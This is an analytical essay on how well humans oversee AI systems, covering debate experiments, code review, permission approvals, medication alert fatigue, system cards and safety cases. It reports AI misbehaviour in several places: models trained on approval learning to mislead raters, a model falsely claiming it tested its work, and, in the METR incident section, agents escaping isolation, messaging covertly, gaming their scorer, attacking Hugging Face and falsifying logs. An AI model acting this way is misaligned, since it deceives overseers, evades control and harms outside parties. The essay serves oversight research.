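Judges in Michael and colleagues' study were more accurate with debates than with a single adviser, even though the debates contained about a third less text and about 40 per cent less quoted evidence. An opponent must therefore contribute something besides extra evidence. She can quote the passage that the other side left out. In 52 per cent of the mistaken judgements with a single human adviser, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser. If the opponent fails to challenge a claim, the judge also has some reason to believe it.

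This advantage shrinks when judges can see the evidence. The crowd workers in the single-turn experiment already had the story and the relevant quotations, so the arguments added little beyond more text to read. Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers could search the web, and two outputs arguing for opposite verdicts did not help them. The two-sided explanations in Palod and colleagues' experiment may have helped a little, but the sample was too small to tell.

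An opposing debater helps little if it is no better than the judge at finding the error. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Carro et al., 2026) found that debate helped only when the debaters could classify answers better than the judge. An overseer who knows a subject well may therefore gain more from a quotation or a test result than from a debate between two models.

No experiment here varied the number of rounds while keeping everything else the same, but several results bear on it:

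- In Michael and colleagues' study, judges stopped after one round in a quarter of the debates they got wrong. In another 8 per cent, they stopped immediately after changing sides, before anyone could answer their new reasoning. These shares come from only about 24 mistaken judgements.
- Extra rounds with GPT-4 conveyed almost no information on average. It repeated itself, and 35 per cent of the text it quoted in debates had already appeared.
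- Carro and colleagues had some judges discuss the case with one another for three to ten minutes after the debate. Their accuracy stayed at about 62 per cent, while their confidence rose from 66 to 71 per cent.

A sensible rule would guarantee each side one reply to the judge's current reasoning, then end the debate unless someone has new evidence. Michael and colleagues propose the guaranteed reply. They also gave judges a small penalty for each round, which reflects the attention a round takes but may have encouraged some judges to stop too soon.

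Independent votes seem a better use of several judges' time than discussion. Carro and colleagues formed artificial groups of three people who had seen the same debate. The majority was right in 62.5 per cent of the groups, or 65.3 per cent when the researchers weighted votes by confidence. However, each decision takes three people's time, and voting can't correct a mistake that most judges share. A dishonest AI could look for such mistakes, a strategy known as judge hacking.

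### Answers that learn to persuade

In ordinary training on human approval, a model earns a reward whenever a rater likes its answer, even if the answer only looks right. Debate at least adds an opposing model with an incentive to expose a lie.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of training models on human approval. Participants had a few minutes to judge answers to reading questions and programming problems. After the training, models convinced people more often but did not solve the tasks more accurately. Although nobody had instructed the models to mislead anyone, the rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems.

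This is more direct evidence for Steyvers and colleagues' suggestion that training on human preferences makes models write overly convincing text. Wen and colleagues' participants worked under time pressure, as raters often do. People with more time or better tools might be less affected.

A model can also mislead people because someone instructed it to. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs About Misinformation More Often than Honest Explanations*, Valdemar Danry and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge news headlines. An AI that labelled headlines wrongly changed people's beliefs more when it also gave a deceptive explanation than when it gave only the label. Explanations with invalid logic were less convincing, which offers some protection against badly argued falsehoods but none against valid arguments from false premises.

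*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, was the largest study of AI persuasion before 2026, testing 19 models on almost 77,000 people. Training models to persuade made them up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27 per cent more persuasive. Both had a larger effect than tailoring messages to the individual or using a larger model. The most effective methods worked largely by filling the conversation with information, and they made the models' claims less accurate. Changing a political attitude is different from accepting a wrong answer, but an overseer would have the same difficulty checking many factual claims in a short time.

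The debate experiments measure persuasion in oversight more closely. In a 2023 study by Michael and colleagues, judges were right 87 per cent of the time when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer and only 74 per cent when it argued for the right one, apparently because its false arguments were easy to recognise. Two years later, people who heard GPT-4o argue for a wrong answer about COVID-19 were right only 37 per cent of the time. The tasks differ too much to attribute the whole change to better models, but overseers can no longer rely on a model's arguments for wrong answers being weak.

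Rahman and colleagues had two language models classify the advisers' tactics in their sessions. Conflicting evidence was the most common tactic whether the adviser was right (52 to 56 per cent of cases) or wrong (43 to 48 per cent). Appeals to emotion and attempts to build rapport were rare, so a manipulative tone would not have warned the people being advised.

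## Field studies of people reviewing code, agent actions and alerts

In the experiments on critiques and debates, people usually judged one case at a time, and the researchers knew the right answer. At work, overseers face a steady stream of cases, often while doing another job, and nobody may ever find out which of their decisions were wrong. Field studies therefore give good evidence of how much people check but much weaker evidence of how many errors they miss.

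### How developers check the work of software agents

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. All used agents for professional work at least once a week, 12 of them daily, and 13 had been programming for seven years or more. The researchers asked what the developers did before, during and after an agent's work, then grouped the answers into themes. They recruited through professional contacts, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did.

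The developers put a lot of effort into the period before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed forbidden actions, agreed a plan with the agent and divided the work into small tasks. They rarely watched the agent while it worked, and most never chose to read its reasoning. Most of their checking came at the end, when they relied on shortcuts:

- They judged the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it.
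- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed summaries, function names and lists of changed files, or asked the agent to draw a diagram of its changes.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they did not know. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language he or she had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that it looked legitimate.

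The agent writes its plan before it acts, so reviewers can't use the plan to see where the agent later departed from it. Passing tests are better evidence because they come from running the code, but they cover only the cases their author thought of. Suppose a developer asks for a refund function and the agent overlooks partial refunds. If the agent also writes the tests, it will probably overlook partial refunds again, and every test will pass. One developer, aware of this problem, argued that people could stop reading the code only if they took full responsibility for the tests. Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt safer when they agreed, which is reasonable only if the agents tend to make different mistakes.

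The developers also varied their effort with the stakes. One let the agent "run wild" on prototypes, while another read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system. Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as necessary because there is more material than anyone can read. The interviews support this explanation, but they don't show how well the shortcuts work, because nobody counted the faults that got through. The developers were experienced users and gave their agents fairly small tasks. People with less experience or longer tasks may find it harder to tell what they can safely skim.

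### Code review when output doubles

Code review leaves records, so researchers can measure part of what developers describe in interviews. A developer who wants to change shared code submits a pull request, which a colleague usually reviews before the change is merged into the main version. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one business software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By the end of the study, the company was labelling about 90 per cent of new pull requests as AI-authored.

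| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Requests with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Requests with an AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
| Requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Requests that humans approved without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Requests merged | 91% | 85% |

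IT Brew's *Why developer review requires a hybrid strategy* also reports that human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent. It attributes the figures to Carnegie Mellon and Stanford researchers who studied one mid-size company. That description matches this paper, so the two reports count as one piece of evidence.

Humans reviewed more requests after the change, even though they reviewed a smaller share of them. The company's total volume of requests grew 3.1-fold, so for every 100 requests before the change there were about 310 after it. On these figures, the number with a human review rose from 89 to about 211, and the number with a written comment rose from 39 to about 65. The number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold, from 11 to about 99.

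The number of people reviewing grew only 1.5-fold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This looks like a limit on how much reviewers can read closely, although the lack of a comment is an imperfect sign of skimming. A reviewer can read a sound change carefully and have nothing to add, or leave a trivial comment on a change they have barely read.

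Review did not get faster either. After the target was set, AI-authored requests took about 20 per cent longer from first human review to merging than other requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. The slowest tenth of requests with a human comment took at least 73 hours from start to finish in 2026, compared with about 63 hours before the surge. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept up by bypassing human reviewers. Late in the period, it introduced AI review with automatic approval for some requests, so part of the fall in human review reflects company policy rather than a loss of diligence.

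### What stable revert rates can show

A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one, usually because the earlier one caused problems. Reverts fell slightly as a share of all requests, and they did not rise as a share of a developer's work when that developer started using AI. Reverts should have risen sharply if the company had begun releasing many changes that broke its product immediately, so the data are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

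The revert counts are much weaker evidence that less human review did no harm. Developers revert a change only if someone notices the fault, traces it to that change and finds it easier to undo than to repair. If the number of faulty changes doubled but developers noticed half as large a share of them, the number of reverts would stay the same. Security holes and code that is hard to maintain may take years to cause trouble. The measure also counts how many requests were reverts without linking each one to the change it undid, so it can't show whether AI-authored changes were undone more often than others.

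He and colleagues also found that requests to fix bugs grew 2.6-fold per developer after allowing for other changes, while requests overall grew 1.8-fold. They could not tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old faults or new ones. In the week after an AI-authored change was merged, the developer responsible for it was about five percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix in the same repository, but also about five points more likely to submit a new feature. This suggests that developers were doing more work, more than that their code had more faults. The merge rate is even weaker evidence of code quality, because easier approval can keep it high even if the code gets worse.

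### Review in open-source projects

Public projects offer many more pull requests, but their records are harder to interpret. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents in popular repositories. Of the 12,975 with a recorded review, agents alone reviewed 7,625, humans alone reviewed 1,316, and both reviewed 4,034. Humans left a recorded review on about 16 per cent of all the requests, but they could have looked at a much larger share, since a maintainer can read a change and accept it without leaving a comment.

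*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compared pull requests with and without signs of AI authorship in the repositories of 224 organisations that work on AI. The share reviewed by another person was usually lower for the AI requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so it may come from a few prolific people who use AI heavily and seldom get reviews. Human comments per thousand lines of code also declined, which could mean that reviewers paid less attention or that AI-written changes contained more lines needing no comment.

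The difficulty of the work also matters. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that open-source projects closed most requests written jointly by people and AI without an explicit review. Projects approved requests from contributors with little previous involvement in the code faster, and with less scrutiny, than those from core members. The researchers suggest that these contributors may have been using AI for easy tasks. A brief review can be enough for a simple change, such as a spelling correction.

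### How often users approve an agent's actions

A permission request lets the user decide whether to allow an action before the agent takes it. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accepted 93 per cent of these requests, according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97 per cent, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many users approve by reflex. The rate alone can't establish this, because if one action in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9 per cent.

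Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presented for approval. This fits the interviews, in which developers concentrated on plans and paid little attention to individual steps. But a user may reject a good plan just to ask for a different design, so the gap between 39 and 3 per cent overstates the difference in scrutiny.

Approval rates also exclude actions for which users have turned off permission requests. By June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and most of those rules were broad enough to permit nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks bypassed.

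Experienced users let more of an agent's actions through without approving each one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with its agents. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users approved all actions automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. The rate at which users interrupted the agent also rose over this range, from 5 to 9 per cent. Experienced users may therefore be replacing step-by-step approval with occasional intervention, which could be a better use of their attention. However, people who distrust the agent are less likely to reach 750 sessions, so part of the change may come from who keeps using it.

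*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, cautions against treating repeated approval as a sign of growing trust, since people may also approve out of habit, fatigue or the need to keep work going. It adds that refusing a request may not prevent the outcome, because agents often look for another way to reach it.

### A planted dangerous command

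To test attention more directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They knew it was a study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no real effect. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

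| Dangerous commands | Number |
|---|---|
| Blocked by both tester and classifier | 137 |
| Blocked only by the classifier | 800 |
| Blocked only by the tester | 6 |
| Blocked by neither | 110 |

Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Fatigue could explain the decline, but testers who clicked through quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 requests. Fatigue can't be the main problem, since testers approved about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

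The experiment probably exaggerates how careless people are with their own files. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, had no project to lose, and may have assumed that nothing there could do damage. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was making the classifier the default. Even so, the testers caught only 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands, and real users could catch three times that share and still miss most of them.

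The company's data on real use show a difference in the same direction. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained seriously harmful actions the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those using the classifier. These data are harder to interpret because users chose which mode to work in, so differences in users or tasks could explain some of the gap, and because an AI model graded the harm.

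The form of approval requests may matter as much as their number. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. Of these, 80 involved users who had allowed all actions automatically, and 31 involved requests that had contained too little information, with some overlap. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but authorises whatever code the file contains, so users learn little from it even if they read it carefully. These are reports of failures, so they can't show how often approval goes well.

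### Hospital medication alerts

Researchers have studied a similar problem in hospitals for much longer. Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, drug interactions and unsuitable doses, and doctors can usually override the warnings. In *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed 17 papers and found that clinicians overrode 49 to 96 per cent of safety alerts. They called the result of too many alerts "alert fatigue".

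Many overrides are correct, because the software often warns about a risk that the doctor has already considered. Karen Nanji and colleagues examined 157,483 alerts in *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (2014). Clinicians overrode about 53 per cent of them, and reviewers who checked a sample judged about half of the overrides appropriate. The average concealed a striking contrast:

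| Type of alert | Overridden | Share of overrides that were appropriate | Inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient allergy | 77% | 92% | About 6 |
| Dose or drug unsuitable for the patient's kidneys | 78% | 12% | About 69 |

The last column is calculated from the other two. Anyone who saw only the override rates would think that doctors were handling the two kinds of alert equally well. Similarly, a permission system's approval rate alone doesn't show how well people are judging the requests.

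In *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue* (2017), Jessica Ancker and colleagues studied how 112 primary care clinicians responded to repeated reminders. The likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30 per cent with each additional reminder in the same consultation, and by another 10 per cent for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated earlier ones for the same patient. They found no effect of workload itself, and clinicians did not gradually stop responding to a newly introduced alert. This suggests that clinicians ignore reminders partly because they learn that many contain nothing new. Sicker patients also trigger more reminders, and clinicians may have better reasons to set some of those aside.

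Cutting or ranking alerts can help. In *Tiering Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (2009), Marilyn Paterno and colleagues compared two hospitals that used the same information on drug interactions. Clinicians accepted 29 per cent of interaction alerts at the hospital that ranked them by severity and 10 per cent at the one that did not. The hospitals could have differed in other ways, and acceptance is only an indirect measure of safety.

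Tinka Bakker and colleagues published a stronger test in the *Lancet* in 2024. Nine Dutch intensive care units switched, in random order, to alerts that covered only the drug combinations considered high-risk in intensive care. The units then gave patients 12 per cent fewer high-risk combinations. Some units had not used drug-interaction alerts before, so removing unimportant alerts may not account for the whole improvement. The trial still shows that a short, well-chosen list of alerts can change what doctors do.

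Medication alerts are an imperfect comparison for AI agents' permission requests. A medication alert appears because software has detected a possible problem, but many permission requests appear whenever an agent wants to take a certain type of action, whether or not anything seems wrong. That should make permission requests easier to ignore. Hospitals could also draw on established knowledge of which drug combinations are dangerous, while agent designers are still learning which actions cause harm.

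### When skimming is a reasonable use of time

Skimming may be the best use of limited attention. Suppose a reviewer has ten hours for 60 pull requests. Ten are risky, each with a 20 per cent chance of containing a serious fault, and the other 50 are routine, each with a 2 per cent chance. On average, the 60 requests contain three serious faults. A close reading takes 30 minutes and catches 80 per cent of faults, while a skim takes three minutes and catches 20 per cent.

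| What the reviewer does | Time | Faults caught on average |
|---|---|---|
| Reads 20 requests closely in order of arrival and ignores the rest | 10 hours | 0.8 |
| Skims everything | 3 hours | 0.6 |
| Reads the ten risky requests closely and skims the rest | 7.5 hours | 1.8 |

The third reviewer skims five requests in six and catches more than twice as many faults as the one who never skims. Her advantage depends on recognising which requests are risky. If she picked ten requests at random to read closely, she would catch only 0.9 faults in the same time.

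The field evidence is mixed on whether people choose well what to check closely. The developers who read production code closely and let agents work freely on prototypes were probably directing their attention sensibly, but the doctors who overrode kidney alerts as often as allergy alerts were not. A falling review rate could reflect good or bad choices about what to check, and it could also be a sensible response to better models or better automatic review. He and colleagues did not measure how many faults the AI reviewers caught, which an employer would need to know before deciding how much human review to give up.

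Surveys can't supply that figure. Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, which He and colleagues cite, found that over 70 per cent of developers use AI daily, but that finding doesn't cover how they supervise it. Surveys about checking rely on people's memory of their own habits, and people can't report faults they never noticed.

Skimming could also cause problems later. In their position paper, Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who hand over more of the work get less practice in the skills they need to judge it. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 account of automation, in which operators of a mostly automatic system lose the skill and awareness they need when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues add that later agents could learn from careless approvals, just as models learn from raters' mistakes.

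Some of what the developers described fits this argument. They found agent-written code harder to understand than their own, and one spent a long time working out how to change a font size. However, Mitchell and colleagues cite these interviews to support their position, and Samir Passi worked on both papers, so the two are not independent evidence. Much of the other evidence they cite on declining skill comes from different kinds of automation or from AI used for tasks such as writing essays. None of the field studies of code review tested the same reviewers on known faults for long enough to show whether they were getting worse at finding them.

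## Reviews of long safety documents and incident records

People who decide whether to release or use a model have to judge the whole system, rather than one code change or one agent action at a time, and they rely mostly on documents that the model's developer wrote. Much of the evidence on how well this works comes from case studies in which a few people read the documents closely and reported what they found. These studies can show what a document leaves out or makes hard to check, but not how often ordinary readers reach the wrong verdict.

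### How long the documents are

Anthropic's April *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview lists its last appendix on page 245, so the reported length of 244 pages is slightly too low for the current version. Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 covers one new model in two versions, and Fable 5 is the version with extra safeguards for general release. Its last appendix starts on page 316, and the blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, puts the total at 319 pages. The table gives page counts for the main topics, estimated from the two tables of contents.

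| Topic | Mythos Preview | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons | 31 | 42 |
| Cybersecurity | 7 | 12 |
| Everyday safeguards and bias | 10 | 18 |
| Misuse and hijacking of agents | 7 | 11 |
| Alignment | 91 | 119 |
| Model welfare | 39 | 34 |
| Capabilities | 15 | 56 |

More than half of the growth comes from the chapter on capabilities. Much of that chapter consists of benchmark results, which are probably more useful to a customer choosing a model than to someone judging its safety. At an assumed 300 words a page and 240 words a minute, reading all 319 pages would take more than six and a half hours, not counting time to check the claims or think about them.

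Few overseers need every page. The June card has a seven-page contents list and includes five short examples of the model falling short of human researchers. In one, Claude falsely said it had tested its work from end to end. In another, it tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review. Someone deciding whether to let the model report on its own work could learn a lot from these examples, but only if she knew to look for them. If she read the whole card, the surrounding material might weaken their effect, as irrelevant facts did with auditors.

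Even thezvi, who writes about each new card, skips parts of them. He passed quickly over whatever had changed little since the cards for Mythos Preview and two other recent models. In September, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* again focused on the changes in a card of more than 200 pages. Focusing on changes is a sensible way to save time, but it makes gradual decline easier to miss. A safety score that fell by two points in each of five releases would drop ten points in total, although no single change looked important.

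Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview contains some of the argument. It adds at least 58 pages of reading and refers readers back to the system card for some of its evidence. Anthropic removed parts of the public version to prevent misuse or protect commercial secrets. It gave the full text to an internal review team and promised it to some outside reviewers, saying it would also ask them whether the removals were appropriate.

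The update estimates separately how likely the model is to attempt something harmful and how likely an attempt is to succeed despite monitoring and security. Anthropic describes its sources of evidence as "often independent", but tests of the model's ability to act covertly feed into both estimates. As an invented example, suppose each probability is 1 in 100 if those tests are sound and 1 in 5 if they understate that ability. A reader who trusts the tests would multiply 1 in 100 by 1 in 100 and get a combined risk of 1 in 10,000. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the tests understate the model's ability, the combined risk is about 1 in 480.

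Anthropic rated the overall risk from Mythos Preview as very low, though higher than for earlier models, and supported this rating with hundreds of pages of test results. It gave a less favourable rating in its September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations.

### What a summary leaves out

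Many readers will rely on the summary, so it matters whether it gives the same impression as the full text. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by six researchers at the Norwegian research institute Simula, examines this question among others. It compares the June card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The researchers assessed the documents and did not test the models.

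Simula found that outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results. Some results depended on internal testing software, proprietary methods or very large computing budgets, and others on settings unavailable in the public version of the model. Readers who doubt such a result can't check it by repeating the test, so they must either trust the developer or disregard the result. Simula found similar practices at OpenAI and Google, but judged that Anthropic disclosed more than they did about comparisons with competitors and about test questions that had leaked into training data.

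Simula's most serious criticism is that Anthropic reported declines in safety quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. The card's two-page summary only partly supports this.

| Decline that Simula identified | What Anthropic's summary tells the reader |
|---|---|
| In UK AISI's tests, Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older models to compromise safety research | Nothing about this result; alignment is roughly comparable to one recent model and slightly behind another |
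| Weaker resistance to prompt injection, meaning hidden instructions in material the model reads | Performance is broadly comparable to that of two recent models, with the best result yet on one outside benchmark |
| Poorer handling of conversations about self-harm | There were "some regressions", which new instructions to the model largely dealt with |

The criticism fits the UK AISI result best, because readers who stopped at the summary would not learn of it. Readers would also need to know the underlying rates, since a sevenfold rise could be from 1 to 7 per cent or from 5 to 35 per cent. On prompt injection, Mythos 5 scored between the two older models on tests of coding and computer use, so whether the criticism fits depends on which of them it is compared with. The criticism does not fit self-harm, because Anthropic admitted the decline on the summary's first page.

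Simula also noticed, by comparing the cards side by side, that Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about contaminated training data. A person reading only the new card would have had no reason to expect those details or to treat their absence as a warning.

Simula also objected to a safeguard that reduced the model's performance on some advanced tasks without telling users. The objection appears to refer to the card's first version, of 9 June. Two days later, Anthropic changed its safeguard against using the model to develop competing systems. The revised safeguard passes such requests to an older model and, in Anthropic's apps, notifies the user. Publication can therefore have practical effects even if few people read the whole document, although the card does not explain what prompted the change. Two careful readers may also disagree because they read different versions.

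### Four months' work on one safety case

A safety case should be easier to judge than a system card because it connects each piece of evidence to a claim. Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports how far outside reviewers were able to assess the case.

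The argument has two premises:

- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, which is knowledge of its own circumstances.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these, judging by its performance on tests designed to stand in for them.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, so the reviewers had to decide whether they were true and what exactly they meant.

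Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. Together they had expertise in safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and the testing of AI systems, though some had never worked on a safety case. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they began and could comment on a draft near the end. Each reviewer first read the safety case alone and noted concerns. The group then worked out how the model might cause harm, looked for counterexamples, and wrote three "counter-cases" against relying on the argument.

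Many of the problems the reviewers found were missing details. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers chose their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They could not tell whether the case covered only the language model or also its tools and long-term memory. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees. They did not know whether DeepMind had used the case to make a decision or had written it only as research.

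Barrett and colleagues also disputed the premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Neither failure required concealment. The CrowdStrike example is a good objection because an AI with access to a similar update system might do great damage before anyone could react. The Knight Capital example is weaker because the losses fell well short of the reviewers' own threshold.

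The tests moderately supported the claim that the model did poorly on the particular tasks DeepMind had set, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack the same abilities in real use. One reason is that DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Two reviewers also tried to estimate how much more likely each result would be if the claims were true than if they were false, which is the comparison Good's theorem requires a reader to make. This helped them examine the evidence, but the figures depended so heavily on personal judgement that the paper's main text reports only verbal ratings.

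DeepMind's argument relied partly on human oversight, and one counter-case challenged this. The reviewers objected that the model could produce more than people can realistically review, and that overseers are prone to automation bias and alert fatigue. If so, the documents meant to reassure overseers are based on the assumption that overseers are already doing their job well.

The review does not show how dangerous the model was. The reviewers set out to argue that it was unsafe, which guards well against confirmation bias but makes a long list of faults likely. They also applied the standards of a release decision to a document that may not have supported one. They praised the document's clear structure and found it more explicit than most public justifications for releasing a model. Their study had no answer key either, so it can't show whether they found the most important faults or raised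 false alarms.

The review does show how much a developer can affect how long checking takes. The reviewers found grounds for rejecting the case very early, and if they had been in closer contact with DeepMind, they might have sent it back and asked for the missing information. Instead, they spent time reconstructing risk analyses and system descriptions that DeepMind might have been able to supply. The review took three months, which is a long time in this industry. If a similar review of the Mythos Preview card had begun on the day of publication, Anthropic would have published cards for Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, and Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before it ended.

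### An incident record too large to read

Investigators of an incident at OpenAI had far more information than they could read, unlike Barrett and colleagues, who had too little. In July 2026 the company gave AI agents a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym, some of which were impossible. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages through a shared store of software packages, and they looked for ways to fool the system that scored their work. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to learn how the scoring worked.

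METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three people examined the record. Two worked for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and spoke to nine of its researchers. Their evidence included more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. A token is a fragment of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word. Even if the transcripts averaged only a million tokens, one person reading full time at 240 words a minute would need about 34 years to finish them.

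The investigators therefore had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading. These agents, many of which managed agents of their own, searched for patterns and picked out a small number of passages for people to inspect. The work used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free. The agents also wrote well over 1,000 pages of analysis, which was often hard to follow, and they often failed to highlight the most important findings. Although this was a huge reduction by Simon's rule, three people with six days still couldn't check it all.

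Some of the errors took the investigators a while to notice:

- An analysis agent left out a large amount of data when it prepared an early chart.
- Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.
- A third described how an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face under an innocent label, but did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked another analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the concern.

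The last example shows that a second opinion may add little when it comes from the same model. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The model also had a possible conflict of interest, because about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on it. The investigators did not catch it lying, but were not confident they would have noticed.

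The transcripts were not fully reliable. Agents tried to make it look as if they had solved their tasks legitimately, and at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained actions whose recorded results were false. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". The cases METR found were all small, obvious experiments, but it could not rule out subtler ones. Raw logs are usually the best check on an agent's own account of its work, but they lose much of this value if the agent can alter them.

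The investigators could still check whether they had the right transcripts. They took a random sample of 100 messages and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the message board. Because the sample was random, neither OpenAI nor an analysis agent chose what to include. METR's estimates of who took part are therefore probably more reliable than its anecdotes about agents' motives, some of which depend on AI-written summaries that nobody fully checked.

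More data also changed the investigators' understanding. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI added 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the message board. The investigators did not learn until their third visit that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in a project, was the name of an agent. Someone who read only the first selection, however carefully, could have made the same mistake.

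OpenAI set the period under investigation, agreed on the seven questions with METR, and could remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR also acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators had influenced some drafting decisions. A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* called the terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted the access and editorial independence that American transport accident investigators have. *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, published by The Decoder, reports that METR accepts that a full investigation of such an incident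 could take weeks or months.

### Safety research by AI agents

METR's investigators knew that their AI assistants were unreliable. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* raises the concern that AI-written safety research will look good enough to trust.

A developer can't safely measure how likely its next model is to be scheming by giving the model real opportunities to do harm. Researchers must use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on deliberately misaligned models. They must then judge what each result implies about scheming and combine these judgements into one estimate. Experts disagree about both the individual judgements and how to combine them, and human judgement may be systematically wrong.

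Training agents on human approval can make the remaining errors harder to find. Suppose a body of research contains 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90 per cent of the obvious errors and 10 per cent of the subtle ones. The agents are then trained to avoid the errors that reviewers catch.

| | Errors in the research | Errors that reviewers catch | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
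| Before training | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| After training | 50 | 9 | 41 |

In this hypothetical example, training makes the research better. The reviewers find 82 per cent fewer errors, but the number they miss falls by only 18 per cent. If they judged progress by the errors they found, they would greatly overestimate it.

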